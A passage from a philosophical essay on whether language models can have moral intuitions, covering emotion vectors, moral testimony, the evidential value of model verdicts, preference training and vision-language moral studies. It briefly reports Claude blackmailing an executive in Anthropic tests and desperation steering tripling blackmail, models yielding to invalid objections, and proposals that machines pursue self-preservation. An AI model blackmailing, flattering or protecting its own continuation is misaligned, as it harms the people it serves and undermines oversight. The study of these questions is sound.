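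A better test would combine this study with steering. Researchers could add the "disgusted" vector while a model judged an act that isn't disgusting, such as breaking a promise. A model with human-like intuitions should barely change its verdict, since unrelated disgust hardly affects people's. Researchers could then suppress the vector while the model judged both the broken promise and the family that ate its dog. If the model became much more lenient about the dog but not about the promise, its disgust at the meal would be contributing to the verdict.

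### Do these states reorganise processing?

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", and they stress that this does not imply experience. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that even this claims too much. They ask whether a state does two things that emotions do in people: interpret a situation in the light of its context, and reorganise how the person processes everything else. They do not require a body, a face or conscious feeling. When a person is frightened, her attention narrows to the threat, she decides faster and she becomes more likely to flee, and these changes last as long as the fear does. They think Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts, but that those representations affect its output only as any other feature of the context does.

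Goldenberg and Gross see partial evidence of the first function, but they object that the vectors are too consistent, because brain imaging has not found a distinct, reliable pattern for each human emotion. Fear can look different in two people, or in the same person on two occasions. This is the weaker of their objections. Averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a consistent vector even if the activations varied considerably between stories. Different situations could also put a model in the same state, as when an overdose or a burglar makes the "terrified" vector active. And if the material an emotion is made of doesn't matter, as they say, a network need not vary in the same way as a brain.

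Their second objection is more serious. Each pass through the network has a fixed structure, and they conclude that nothing in it narrows attention or speeds up a decision. The premise is correct, but the conclusion about attention does not follow from it. When a network processes a token, it gives each earlier token a score for relevance and draws information from it in proportion to

weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the tokens

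The attention formula never changes, but the scores depend on the current activations, which steering alters. Suppose only two earlier words, "knife" and "curtains", compete for attention, and their scores are equal, so each has a weight of 50%. If a fear vector raised the score of "knife" by 2, the weight of "knife" would rise to 88% and that of "curtains" would fall to 12%. A network with a fixed structure could therefore narrow its attention to a threat.

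Whether anything in Claude's network works like a gut feeling is an empirical question. Adding almost any vector would change the weight the network gives to some words, so a change alone would prove nothing. Goldenberg and Gross ask for changes that make sense as effects of an emotion. A vector for fear should increase the weight of words about the threat and reduce the weight of others across many different texts, while a vector for an unemotional concept such as "rectangular" should not.

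The time per token is fixed, but a model in thinking mode could, in principle, also decide faster by deliberating for fewer tokens. Researchers could count the tokens it writes before deciding, with and without the "desperate" vector, and check whether the vector makes it consider fewer alternatives.

Goldenberg and Gross also mention the type and likelihood of responses, and the Anthropic results partly meet their standard on this point. Desperation more than tripled the rate of blackmail. Strong anger replaced one kind of response with another and seemed to disrupt planning. These effects matter even if, as a critic could object, the model was only writing what an enraged character would do. The assistant acts by writing what its character does, so a state that changes the character's choices also changes the assistant's.

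### Can earlier tokens supply persistence?

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that stays active, but did not find a convincing one. The emotion vectors mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the "sad" vector may not stay active.

The researchers therefore trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions and might express it, hide it or discuss a neutral topic. On new dialogues of the same kind, it identified the emotion 39% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic, and 71% to 83% in the other conditions. Guessing would have been right about 7% of the time. But the classifier hardly responded to ordinary documents, and the passages that affected it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned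 quirks of the artificial dialogues.

A network can also carry an emotion forward by drawing on its stored activations for every earlier token in the conversation. In one test, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical words. Before the reply, the "happy" vector was much more active in the "really good" version. In another test, referring back to a calm or upset person reactivated the vector for that person's emotion.

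This is like a man who forgets each quarrel within seconds but rereads his diary before every sentence he speaks. He would be consistently cold to the neighbour who had insulted him, and his friends would say he was still angry, but between readings anger would not be affecting him. He could also skip the entry about the insult when it seemed irrelevant, whereas an ordinary bad mood affects how people deal with things unrelated to its cause.

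This difference matters a great deal for a mood, but a moral gut feeling needs less persistence. Haidt's students had to keep their reaction to Julie and Mark only while the interviewer argued with them about the story. A model in that position would still have the story among its earlier tokens and could return to it at every step. If it responded the same way each time, that would serve the same function as persistence for as long as the conversation lasted. Goldenberg and Gross ask for a "sustained" reorganisation, and it is unclear whether they would accept one that the network rebuilds for every token. I think they should if only the function matters.

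One experiment could test most of these requirements together, preferably on a base model that continues transcripts of interviews. Researchers would look for a state that becomes active when the model reads about wrongdoing that nobody in the text has called wrong, such as Tom opening the letters. They would check that the state was active before the verdict. They would also check that strengthening it made the speaker in the transcript give more weight to the letters and the neighbour's absence, decide faster, and become more likely to avoid Tom. An interviewer would then rebut each of the speaker's reasons, and the researchers would record whether the state returned and whether the speaker kept the same verdict. Finally, they would suppress the state and ask whether Tom did wrong and what most people would say about him. If the model stopped condemning Tom but could still predict that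 other people would condemn him, its own verdict would depend on the state in a way that its knowledge of other people's verdicts did not.

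## Does moral knowledge require having felt anything?

Nobody has shown whether language models feel anything. Suppose a text-only model feels nothing but gives the same moral verdicts as people. It would lack moral intuitions in the feeling sense, and a sceptic can offer four reasons why this matters. The model may have missed something that only experience teaches, it may have accepted its moral views on trust, it may know the rules without caring about them, and its verdicts may be worthless as evidence.

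### A reader who has never been in pain

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a neuroscientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. Jackson thinks it is obvious that she learns something new when she walks out and sees a ripe tomato.

The moral version needs someone who has read everything about pain and never felt any. Call her Clara. She knows which nerves fire when people are hurt, what patients tell their doctors, and what philosophers have written about cruelty, but she has never had an unpleasant feeling of any kind. One day she acquires the capacity for pain and burns her hand on a stove. A sceptic can argue as follows:

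1. Before the burn, Clara knew everything about pain that text can teach.
2. The burn teaches her something new about pain.
3. Part of what she learns is moral, such as that pain is bad or why it is wrong to cause it.
4. A text-only model that feels nothing is at best in Clara's position before the burn.

So the model lacks some moral knowledge.

Most people would accept premise 2, so the argument depends on what exactly Clara learns. Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, defends something close to premise 3. He argues that a person who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge about what there is reason to do. He was arguing against theories that tie a person's reasons to the motives she already has, but the sceptic can use the claim too.

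Hedonists have a further reason to accept premise 3. They think that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, and they can say that we learn that pain is bad by feeling it, without needing an argument. If so, Clara had only heard that pain is bad, and the rest of ethics depends on that fact.

But Clara may have learned only what pain is like and gained no moral knowledge. She already knew that people scream when they are burned, beg for it to stop and blame anyone who burns them on purpose, so it would be strange to say she had no idea that burning people was wrong.

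David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed a third reading for Mary, that she gains abilities but learns no new fact. Clara can now recognise pain when she has it, remember it and imagine it. These abilities could still make her a better judge, since Rawls in 1951 required competent judges to imagine what was at stake for other people. But Clara also seems to learn an explanation. She always knew that people snatch their hands away from hot stoves, and now she understands why in a new way.

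The best reply to the sceptic is Semler's (2025) argument in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that moral concepts and moral understanding do not require conscious experience. We think about other people's pain from the outside, and Clara can do that too. A person who has never lost anyone can have the concept of grief. Semler also borrows the philosopher Lidal Dror's point about oppression that outsiders may not know exactly what an insult feels like to its target, but what matters morally is that it hurt, and perhaps how much. Clara can learn from other people's words and choices that burns are usually worse than bruises.

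Semler adds that a woman who has felt ordinary sadness can't claim on that basis to understand depression, so extrapolating from our own feelings cannot be how we understand other people's. This seems right about depression, but it shows only that a little experience may not be enough, not that a person could manage with none. Someone who has never been bereaved has probably still missed a friend, whereas Clara had no unpleasant feeling to start from.

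How much Clara had missed also depends on what makes pain bad. In 1948, doctors reported on ten dying patients who had been given lobotomies to relieve severe pain. The patients said they noticed some pain when they thought about it but were indifferent to it. Many philosophers think that a pain nobody dislikes is not bad in itself, and some conclude that pain is bad simply because people dislike it. If that is right, text is a good source, because people write a lot about what they want to stop. Even chatbots from 2023 matched people's ratings of how good or bad things are.

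In *Pain, dislike and experience*, Kahane (2009) denies that this conclusion follows. Someone can agree that an undisliked pain isn't bad and still think that other pains are bad because of how they feel. In that case, Clara knew from her reading that pain was bad but had never experienced what makes it bad.

This would still leave her with most of her moral knowledge, including her knowledge that people should keep promises and that Tom should not have opened his neighbour's letters. A sceptic needs a sentimentalist premise to extend the argument to wrongness in general. Raffaele Rodogno, whose view Semler discusses, argues that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without moral emotions. He compares such a person to a blind woman with a device that measures the frequency of light. She can use the word "red" correctly in most ways but cannot grasp how colours relate to moods.

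Semler replies that this sets the standard for having a concept too high. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why. The studies of people blind from birth support Semler, since their participants reasoned well about how colour works. So Clara probably did know that causing pain is wrong before she burned her hand, much as a man can know that childbirth hurts. She knew it because other people had told her, and some philosophers think that being told isn't good enough in morality.

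### Taking morality on trust

Suppose a friend tells you that it is wrong to eat meat but gives no reason. If you adopt her view just because she holds it, you are relying on what philosophers call pure moral testimony. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, observes that many people find this odd, although nobody objects if you take the same friend's word that animals can suffer. This oddity is the basis of a second argument against the model:

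1. A text-trained model has its moral views only on other people's word.
2. Someone who holds a moral view only on another person's word may know that it is true, but does not understand why.
3. A good moral judge understands why.

So the model is not a good moral judge, even when its verdicts are correct.

Critics of relying on moral testimony usually accept that it can give knowledge. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes Robert Hopkins, who thinks that people could learn moral truths from testimony but that some other norm prohibits forming moral beliefs that way. Hills thinks that people who rely on testimony lack understanding. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told her to does the right thing, but she is not responding to the reasons that make it right, so her act lacks moral worth.

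According to Hills, a person understands why an act is wrong only if they judge that it is wrong, judge correctly what makes it wrong, and have six abilities. The table applies them to Tom, who opened his neighbour's private letters without her consent, and to a similar case in which a landlord reads a tenant's diary.

| Ability | Example | Evidence about models |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See the point when the neighbour says her letters were private | Chatbots appear to do this |
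| Explain the verdict in your own words | Say why Tom did wrong | People have rated chatbot explanations highly |
| Go from the reason to the verdict | "The letters were private, so he did wrong" | Base models usually agree with people in clear cases |
| Do the same in a similar case | "The diary was private, so the landlord did wrong" | Good in some new cases, worse when there are distracting details |
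| Go from the verdict to the reason | "He did wrong because the letters were private" | Good answers, but perhaps from memory |
| Do the same in a similar case | "The landlord did wrong because the diary was private" | Little direct evidence |

The high ratings come from a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, in which people rated a chatbot's responses to moral scenarios above those of human writers. But training on text full of moral arguments prepares a model well to write more of them. Researchers have also paid less attention to the later abilities. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' ethical competence, and found that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgements in carefully chosen scenarios.

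Semler thinks that models only appear to have these abilities, especially the last three. Part of her evidence is a 2023 study by Boshi Wang and colleagues, in which models answered difficult questions correctly but often abandoned their answers when a user raised an invalid objection. Someone who understood why an answer was right should be harder to talk out of it. But her evidence only covers models up to OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and some of it is out of date. She cites models' poor scores on the ETHICS benchmark as a sign that they lack moral knowledge, but two of the base models that Alizadeh and colleagues later tested did well on its commonsense part.

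The fourth ability is probably the most important, because without it a learner can judge only the cases people have already explained. Hills quotes the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism. He recognises blatant cases, and sometimes subtle ones once somebody explains them, but he is bad at applying the word "sexist" to new cases. Several models in *Discerning What Matters* had a similar weakness with new stories.

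It is also unclear whether a base model meets Hills's first condition, which is to judge that Tom did wrong. The same model can continue an essay that condemns him or one that defends him. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this pluralism, meaning that a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks instead of a stable one. A barrister can also argue either side, but she has an opinion of her own. The consistent labels that ICM recovers suggest that one pattern of verdicts is easier to draw from a base model than others. That is something like having an opinion, but the labels could equally reflect what the model has learned about most people's opinions.

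The best reply to the argument from testimony is that children also learn much of their morality from other people. Children are told that hitting is wrong long before they could defend the claim, and Hills reports wide agreement that they may trust such testimony. Erich Matthew Jones argues that we should take seriously the idea that all justified moral belief ultimately rests on testimony. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that testimony can pass on moral reasons as well as verdicts, and that people can then act well for those reasons.

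Premise 1 also misdescribes the training text. Besides bare verdicts, people write explanations, quarrels and novels in which a betrayal has consequences. People also contradict one another, so a model cannot simply adopt what it reads. If the model finds a pattern in thousands of conflicting verdicts and applies that pattern to a landlord nobody has written about, it isn't relying on anyone else's judgment of that landlord.

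Semler sees an important difference between models and children, who may begin by seeking praise and avoiding scolding but later learn to reflect on moral principles and criticise them. She compares ChatGPT to a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He has a reason to keep quiet, but not a moral one, and she thinks the same is true of a chatbot that avoids racist language because people gave such language low ratings.

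A base model is not trained on ratings, but a similar objection applies because it was trained only to predict the next word. However, how the network was trained does not settle whether it now treats the privacy of the letters as a reason, just as a child's fear of scolding does not settle what she will care about at thirty.

A more serious difference is that a boy whose father tells him "You hurt her" already knows what it is to be hurt. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's six abilities leave out the importance of first-hand experience. On Sliwa's own account, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, which people can have without being able to explain themselves. Together, these claims make it easier for a model with good verdicts and poor explanations to count as having moral understanding, but harder for a model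 that has experienced nothing. If the relevant difference is that the boy has experience and the model doesn't, the problem is the same as Clara's and has little to do with testimony.

Robert Howell raises a different worry about people who defer, which Hills also discusses. Someone who learns from a friend that she ought to help the needy may have no desire to do it, and may not "see" that it is right, as most people do. Her new belief may also be unconnected to her other beliefs. Hills answers that a person can also see that something is right without caring much about it, and that trusting a reliable friend can be a first step towards better-connected beliefs. A judge who knows what is right but has no desire to do it would still be disturbing.

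### Knowing the rules and not caring

Most people with psychopathy can tell which acts others condemn, and Damasio's patient Elliot still reasoned well about moral dilemmas, but this knowledge did little to guide their conduct. A sceptic can attribute this to their lack of normal affect and argue that a model that feels nothing at all would also know the rules without caring about them.

The comparison holds in one important respect, since giving the right answers doesn't show that someone will act on them. Like Aharoni's prisoners, a chatbot that passes a moral test may have shown only that it can identify what other people condemn. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models engage in "moral ventriloquism", producing the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. Unlike people, the models they tested reasoned at almost the same level in every dilemma.

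The comparison with psychopaths fails in other respects. A psychopathic offender wants money, status or revenge, and lacks the concern for others that would hold him back. A model that felt nothing would lack that concern, but it would also lack his desires. Whether it did harm would depend on what else drove its output. This is not entirely reassuring, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive in some of Anthropic's tests without anyone first giving it human desires. But this behaviour came from its training and the situation, and the comparison does not help to predict it.

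The human cases are also less extreme than the imagined model. People with psychopathy feel pain and anger, and Elliot had three decades of ordinary emotional life before his operation. The closest cases are Anderson's two patients, who suffered prefrontal injuries in infancy. They reasoned about moral dilemmas like young children. The comparison would lead us to expect base models to do badly too, but they give adult verdicts on clear everyday cases. Either the models learned those verdicts in a way that was not open to the patients, or the patients' injuries damaged more than feeling.

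Lack of feeling may also not explain the human cases. Semler notes that people with psychopathy have trouble governing themselves in other ways, such as failing to act on their own plans. Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from autism. Jeanette Kennett argues that autistic people lack empathy but can make moral judgements, so moral agency does not require empathy. Elisa Aaltola replies that autistic people often struggle to work out what others feel but do share those feelings, and concludes that moral agency depends on sharing them. Both arguments generalise broadly about a very varied group of people, so neither should carry much weight.

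The best reply to the sceptic is that caring about what is right may not require feeling. People sometimes do the right thing out of habit, or because they think it is their duty, without expecting to feel good afterwards. Semler concludes that something other than conscious feeling, such as a settled goal, could move an agent to act morally. If so, a model would need only states that motivate it as concern motivates people, which means having intuitions in the role sense. The steering experiments on Claude show that internal states can change what a model does, but not that any of them amounts to moral concern.

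Carissa Véliz thinks that moral agents must "feel the pull" of moral reasons, but Semler disagrees. Semler asks us to imagine discovering that a woman had felt nothing while making a long series of sensible moral decisions, each adjusted to the facts. We would not conclude that she had ignored the reasons. This seems right if we only want to know whether she responds to reasons. But we also want people who have wronged us to feel sorry, and an apology from this woman would be worth less than most. Semler accepts that artificial agents without consciousness could not fill every role in a moral community, even if they were genuine moral agents.

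### What a model's verdict is worth as evidence

A philosopher who is testing a principle can ask colleagues or the public what they think of a case, and now she can ask a model too. The last argument for doubt is about whether she should count its answer:

1. A verdict is new evidence only if it depends on whether the act is wrong in some way that the verdicts she already has do not.
2. A text-trained model copies people's verdicts.

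So once she knows what people think, the model's verdict tells her nothing more.

Bayes' theorem shows why the reasoning is sound if premise 2 is true. Let W be the hypothesis that a certain act is wrong. Anyone who doubts that there are moral facts can take W to mean that people would still condemn the act after thinking it through. Suppose that W has a probability of 50% to begin with, and that a majority of people condemn an act 80% of the time if it is wrong and 20% of the time if it is not. A survey then finds that most people condemn this act. The odds that it is wrong are now

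(0.5 / 0.5) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4 to 1,

which is a probability of 80%.

The philosopher then asks a model, which also condemns the act. Suppose the model has learned to repeat the majority's verdict and does so 95% of the time, whether or not the majority is right. Given that most people condemn the act, the model will condemn it with a probability of 0.95 if it is wrong and 0.95 if it isn't. The odds become

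4 × (0.95 / 0.95) = 4 to 1,

so the probability is still 80%. She could ask a thousand copies of the model and learn nothing more. The same is true of people. If a thousand villagers took their view from one preacher, they count as one witness.

An independent judge who was right 80% of the time would have raised the odds to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. A real model might fall in between. The table shows the probability that the act is wrong, given that most people condemn it, for four imaginary models.

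| How the model reaches its verdict | If it also condemns the act | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Copies people, with random slips | 80% | 80% |
| Judges independently, right 80% of the time | 94% | 50% |
| Copies people in 90% of cases, judges independently in 10% | 81% | 50% |
| Copies in 80%, answers at random in 10%, judges independently in 10% | 81% | 68% |

The third model's agreement is almost uninformative, because it would probably have agreed in any case. Its disagreement is as informative as an independent judge's, because it disagrees only when its answer was independent. Disagreement can therefore be much more informative than agreement, but less so when some answers are random, as the last row shows.

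*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* considers using models in this way. It discusses "non-predictive" research, which treats a model's answers as potentially better than people's, whereas most researchers who put philosophical cases to a model want to predict what people would answer. People misunderstand thought experiments and respond to details that should not matter, and a model might in time avoid both mistakes. The paper reports a test of this with questions about free will in a deterministic world, where earlier events fix everything that happens. The model understood the scenarios better than human participants did, but the framing and order of the questions still affected its answers.

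Better comprehension is an advantage, because a survey answer about a misunderstood case is not evidence about that case. But if a model's answers change with the order of the questions, like those of the model in the last row of the table, its disagreement with people counts for less. Philosophers can reduce this problem by asking each question in many ways and keeping only the answers that stay the same. They would still have to ask where a stable disagreement came from, since post-training can give every chatbot a similar bias, such as the preference for answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

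It is hard to say what independent judgement would be in a model that has learned everything from people. It might mean applying a pattern found in many of their verdicts to a case where they make an exception. For example, most people condemn causing animals needless pain, but most also eat meat from farms that cause it. A model that had learned the general pattern might condemn the farms. Its disagreement would be useful because it would reveal a conflict in people's own judgements, which they would have to resolve by reflective equilibrium. Once they noticed the conflict, they could weigh it themselves, and the model's verdict would add nothing more.

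A model's copied verdict is also useful when there is no original to consult. Take a new case about which nobody has asked the public, and suppose that the model correctly predicts the majority's verdict 90% of the time. If the act is wrong, the probability that the model condemns it is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and if the act is not wrong, it is 0.26. So if the model condemns the act, the probability that it is wrong rises from 50% to 74%. If a survey later shows that most people condemn it too, the probability becomes 80%, exactly as if nobody had asked the model. The model's verdict was a forecast of the evidence, and the survey has replaced it.

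Such forecasts may become important if AI systems have to act in situations that nobody has faced before. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith argues that developers need systems that can extend concepts such as honesty, harm and manipulation to radically new cases as people would on reflection. "Human-like philosophy" here means the kind of reflective equilibrium that people would endorse, which may depend on contingent facts about human beings. By this standard, a model does not need to feel anything if it can work out where people's reflection would lead.

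Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is optimistic about AI systems' philosophical abilities, partly on the grounds that philosophy needs no contact with the physical world, and partly on the grounds that machines could plausibly mimic whatever lets people know philosophical truths. The first reason assumes that Clara's burn taught her nothing of moral importance, which Kahane would deny. The second is more plausible, but a machine that mimics only people's verdicts predicts their evidence without adding any of its own.

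Predicting what people will conclude after reflection is harder than predicting their first answers, because they revise their principles partly in response to how new cases strike them. Many people would accept "Save as many lives as possible" until they heard about the surgeon and the healthy man. If nobody had yet thought of that case, a model that felt no horror would have to predict people's horror from what they had written about other killings.

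## What human ratings, images and bodies would add to text

A model trained only on text must infer people's reactions to a new case from what they wrote about old ones, because it has no other evidence (Premise 4). Developers can also train it on people's ratings of its answers or on pictures, and in principle they could build it into a machine with a body to look after. Each could supply something that text leaves out, but a model might still not learn moral intuitions from it.

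### Choosing between two answers

Suppose Tom tells a chatbot that he has opened his neighbour's letters and asks what to do before she gets home. Answer A advises him to own up. Answer B explains how to reseal the envelopes. A rater reads both, dislikes B and clicks on A. Her click records her dislike, even though she may never have written about resealing envelopes and might struggle to explain why B bothers her.

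Developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to turn many such clicks into scores. If r is an answer's score, they assume that

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.3, the difference is 1.2 and the probability that the rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(-1.2)) = 0.77. If she picks A, training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If she picks B, training narrows it about three times as strongly, because that choice was less expected. Further training then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

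The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both would leave it at 0.77. A rater who picks the less bad of two answers she finds appalling therefore supplies the same data as a rater who picks the better of two answers she likes. The choice alone does not show whether the rater thinks either answer is wrong.

Each choice also carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both answers were equally likely to win. With a probability of 0.77, the average is

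−(0.77 log₂ 0.77 + 0.23 log₂ 0.23) = 0.78 bits.

A million human choices between two responses hold at most 125 kilobytes of information, about a twenty-fourth the size of *War and Peace*. They can still have a large effect because every choice concerns something the model might write. If a model already represents the difference between owning up and hiding the evidence, a few thousand choices might be enough to link that difference to people's approval.

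Like text, ratings cannot separate inner states that lead to the same behaviour. When raters choose between two answers, one who feels sick at answer B and one who calmly disapproves of it both choose answer A.

There is little evidence that human ratings improve a model's moral verdicts. In clear everyday cases, base models did at least as well without human labels as with them, and post-training probably gave chatbots some new biases. Post-training also made Claude less willing to choose harmful activities, but it is unclear how much of that came from human ratings.

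### Guidelines and ratings from other models

A rater's choice reflects her own reaction only if nothing else decides it. Developers usually give raters written guidelines, for example to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Guidelines make ratings more consistent, but when a rater follows one against her own inclination, her choice reflects the guideline, which was already in writing. If the guidelines settled 80% of comparisons, a million choices would contain at most 200,000 bits of information about reactions that nobody had written down.

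The way researchers collect ratings can also filter out first reactions. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how acceptable various actions were on a five-point scale. Whenever a rating differed from a model's prediction by at least a point, the software prompted the rater to confirm it. Raters could keep their ratings, but they saw the prompt only when they disagreed with the model, which may have nudged some of them towards the model's prediction. A rating that someone has reconsidered and kept is also closer to one of Rawls's considered judgements than to a gut feeling.

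Developers sometimes use models as raters because people are slow and expensive. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using a list of written principles. A model that learned from text and applies written principles adds no wordless human reactions, except any it picked up from earlier human ratings.

Models can also extend a small set of human ratings to more pictures. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, started with 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated 820,525 times. They trained a classifier on these ratings and used it to label pictures from two larger collections. The classifier supplied the labels for about 84% of their 15,000 training pictures. Training on all these labels improved their system's recognition of moral content in pictures and captions. But the classifier could only extend patterns in the original ratings.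 If a picture showed a kind of cruelty absent from the first 2,941, the classifier might label it neutral even if it shocked a person.

### What a picture supplies

Condez and colleagues write that pictures can evoke moral intuitions almost instantly, whereas text usually takes more effort to interpret. Pictures also convey a lot through people's facial expressions and positions, which writers may not describe.

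The viewer of a picture also has to work out which details matter. In the sentence "Tom opened his neighbour's letters", the writer has already picked out the important fact. A photograph of the same moment might show a hallway, a coat, a cat and a torn envelope with someone else's name on it. Several chatbots did badly when stories mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, so practice with pictures might help them.

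A picture gives a network the cause of a reaction but not the reaction itself. When a woman sees a photograph of a frightened child, her body responds. A network receives numbers that stand for colours and typically learns which words go with them. Pictures can therefore ground words in something like sight, and they seem to have helped chatbots match people's ratings of visual qualities. But they do not make anything good or bad for the network, which would have to learn what is good or bad from captions or ratings.

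### The same dilemma in words and in pictures

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested six models that accept both text and images, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They presented each dilemma in three ways. In the text condition, the model read a short description. In the image condition, it saw a scene in the style of a sandbox video game, with the description written in the picture. In the caption condition, it first described the picture and copied out the writing, then decided from these notes. Comparing the image and caption conditions separates the effect of seeing a picture from the effect of having more detail.

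One experiment varied how many people an act would save and how many it would kill. With text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when the act would kill ten people for every one it saved, and about 60% when it would save ten for every one it killed. With images, it acted 30% to 35% of the time whatever the numbers were. LLaVA 1.6 34B seldom acted with text and almost always acted with images.

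Preferences about whom to save also weakened. With text, the models strongly favoured people over animals, the young over the old, and civilians over criminals. These preferences were somewhat weaker with captions, and nearly all of them shrank towards zero with images. Some models also became more willing to harm one person as a means of saving others, or to act when they would benefit themselves. In the table's two examples, a positive number means that the feature made the model more likely to act, and a negative number means less likely.

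| Feature of the dilemma | Model | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting harms someone as a means | Llama 3.2 90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| Acting benefits the decision-maker | LLaVA 1.6 34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

The effect varied between models. Gemini weighed numbers more consistently across conditions than most other models, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller.

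Yang and colleagues suggest that images trigger fast, intuition-like processing that overrides deliberation, but the changes do not look much like human intuition. In Greene's theory, a fast emotional response stops people from pushing the man off the footbridge, whereas images made some of these models more willing to use a person as a means. Few people's gut reactions would treat a child and an animal as nearly interchangeable. The flattened preferences look more like a failure to use information.

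Yang and colleagues also propose that safety training has mostly covered text and that its effects therefore do not carry over to images. This could explain why Gemini often refused to answer in the text and caption conditions but almost never did in the image condition.

The models could copy the writing in the pictures almost perfectly when asked, so they could read it, but this does not show that they used it when asked for a decision. The main experiments also included no human participants, so they cannot show how much the same game-like scenes would flatten people's preferences.

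Park and colleagues found that models often neglected pictures. They paired 8,444 computer-generated pictures with 21,977 written actions. For 82% of the actions, raters said their judgement depended on the picture, either alone or together with the text. In one example, someone who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The text alone sounds risky, but the picture shows a concerned adult in a public place in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral.

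The researchers then looked at pairs of actions that shared a picture and whose average human ratings differed by at least a point. Models ordered only 53% to 62% of these pairs the way people did, while guessing would get about half right. Removing the picture rarely changed a model's verdict, even when its explanation seemed to depend on what the picture showed.

Pictures therefore changed verdicts a great deal in Yang's study and hardly at all in Park's. Both results make sense if these models judge mainly from plain text, since Park's models were given the action in plain text and could neglect the picture, while Yang's had to get everything from the picture. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, also found that misleading text changed the moral verdicts of 23 such models more often than misleading additions to images did.

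This evidence suggests a weak link between vision and moral judgement, which in current models depends mostly on language. It does not show that the models have visual intuitions that a better link would reveal. Photographs without any writing would make a cleaner test. If a model's description of Tom's hallway mentioned the torn envelope but its verdict did not reflect it, the fault would lie in the link between vision and judgement. If the description omitted the envelope, the model might never have registered it as important.

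### Goals that nobody states

The body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and fluid balance within narrow limits, though people seldom think about any of them. If any state that a system works to maintain counts as a value, as when a thermostat maintains a room's temperature, then bodies have thousands of values that people never state. A girl with anorexia may insist that she must not eat while her heart is failing for lack of food. A machine that learned only from what people say and choose would get a misleading picture of what is good for her.

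This is a fair objection to treating stated preferences as a complete record of people's interests, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that a text-trained model can acquire moral intuitions. Medical textbooks describe these bodily mechanisms in detail, so such a model can contain more information about blood sugar than most people have. Text doesn't provide the girl's current pulse, but a sensor could.

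The body's goals also don't settle moral questions. The way the body regulates blood sugar, for example, has no bearing on whether Tom should have opened the letters. A dying patient may refuse further treatment while his heart and lungs keep working to keep him alive, and many people think his wishes should prevail.

Bodily regulation may matter more as a source of valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. A child can learn from the results of a shove only if some results, such as pain or a scolding, are already unpleasant. The program that trains a text-only model computes the loss the same way whether a story describes a picnic or a massacre.

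### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving machines a comparable source of value. They noted that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without saying whose goals. In their view, an intelligent agent's overall goal should be to preserve itself, as organisms do through homeostasis, which keeps their internal conditions within survivable limits. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think a robot able to sense threats to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour.

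That last step is doubtful. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) gives the example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. The Roomba already regulates an internal condition it depends on to operate, but that gives us little reason to think it feels hungry.

Self-preservation is also not the same as morality, but Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to explain how one could lead to the other in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. The agent they describe is vulnerable, because events can damage the parts with which it senses and acts, and mortal, because it can enter a state from which it cannot recover. To avoid such states for a long time, it should keep its empowerment high, meaning its capacity to influence which of many future states comes about. In a fully predictable world, an agent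 that could bring about eight different states would have log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and a dead agent, with only one possible state, would have log₂ 1 = 0.

Other agents can widen or narrow these options, so an agent that depends on a partner has a reason to keep the partner functioning. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that such an agent has no fixed boundary between itself and its surroundings. It may come to model a reliable partner as an extension of itself, and then protect the partner's options along with its own. They present this as a theory, with a framework for testing it in simulations.

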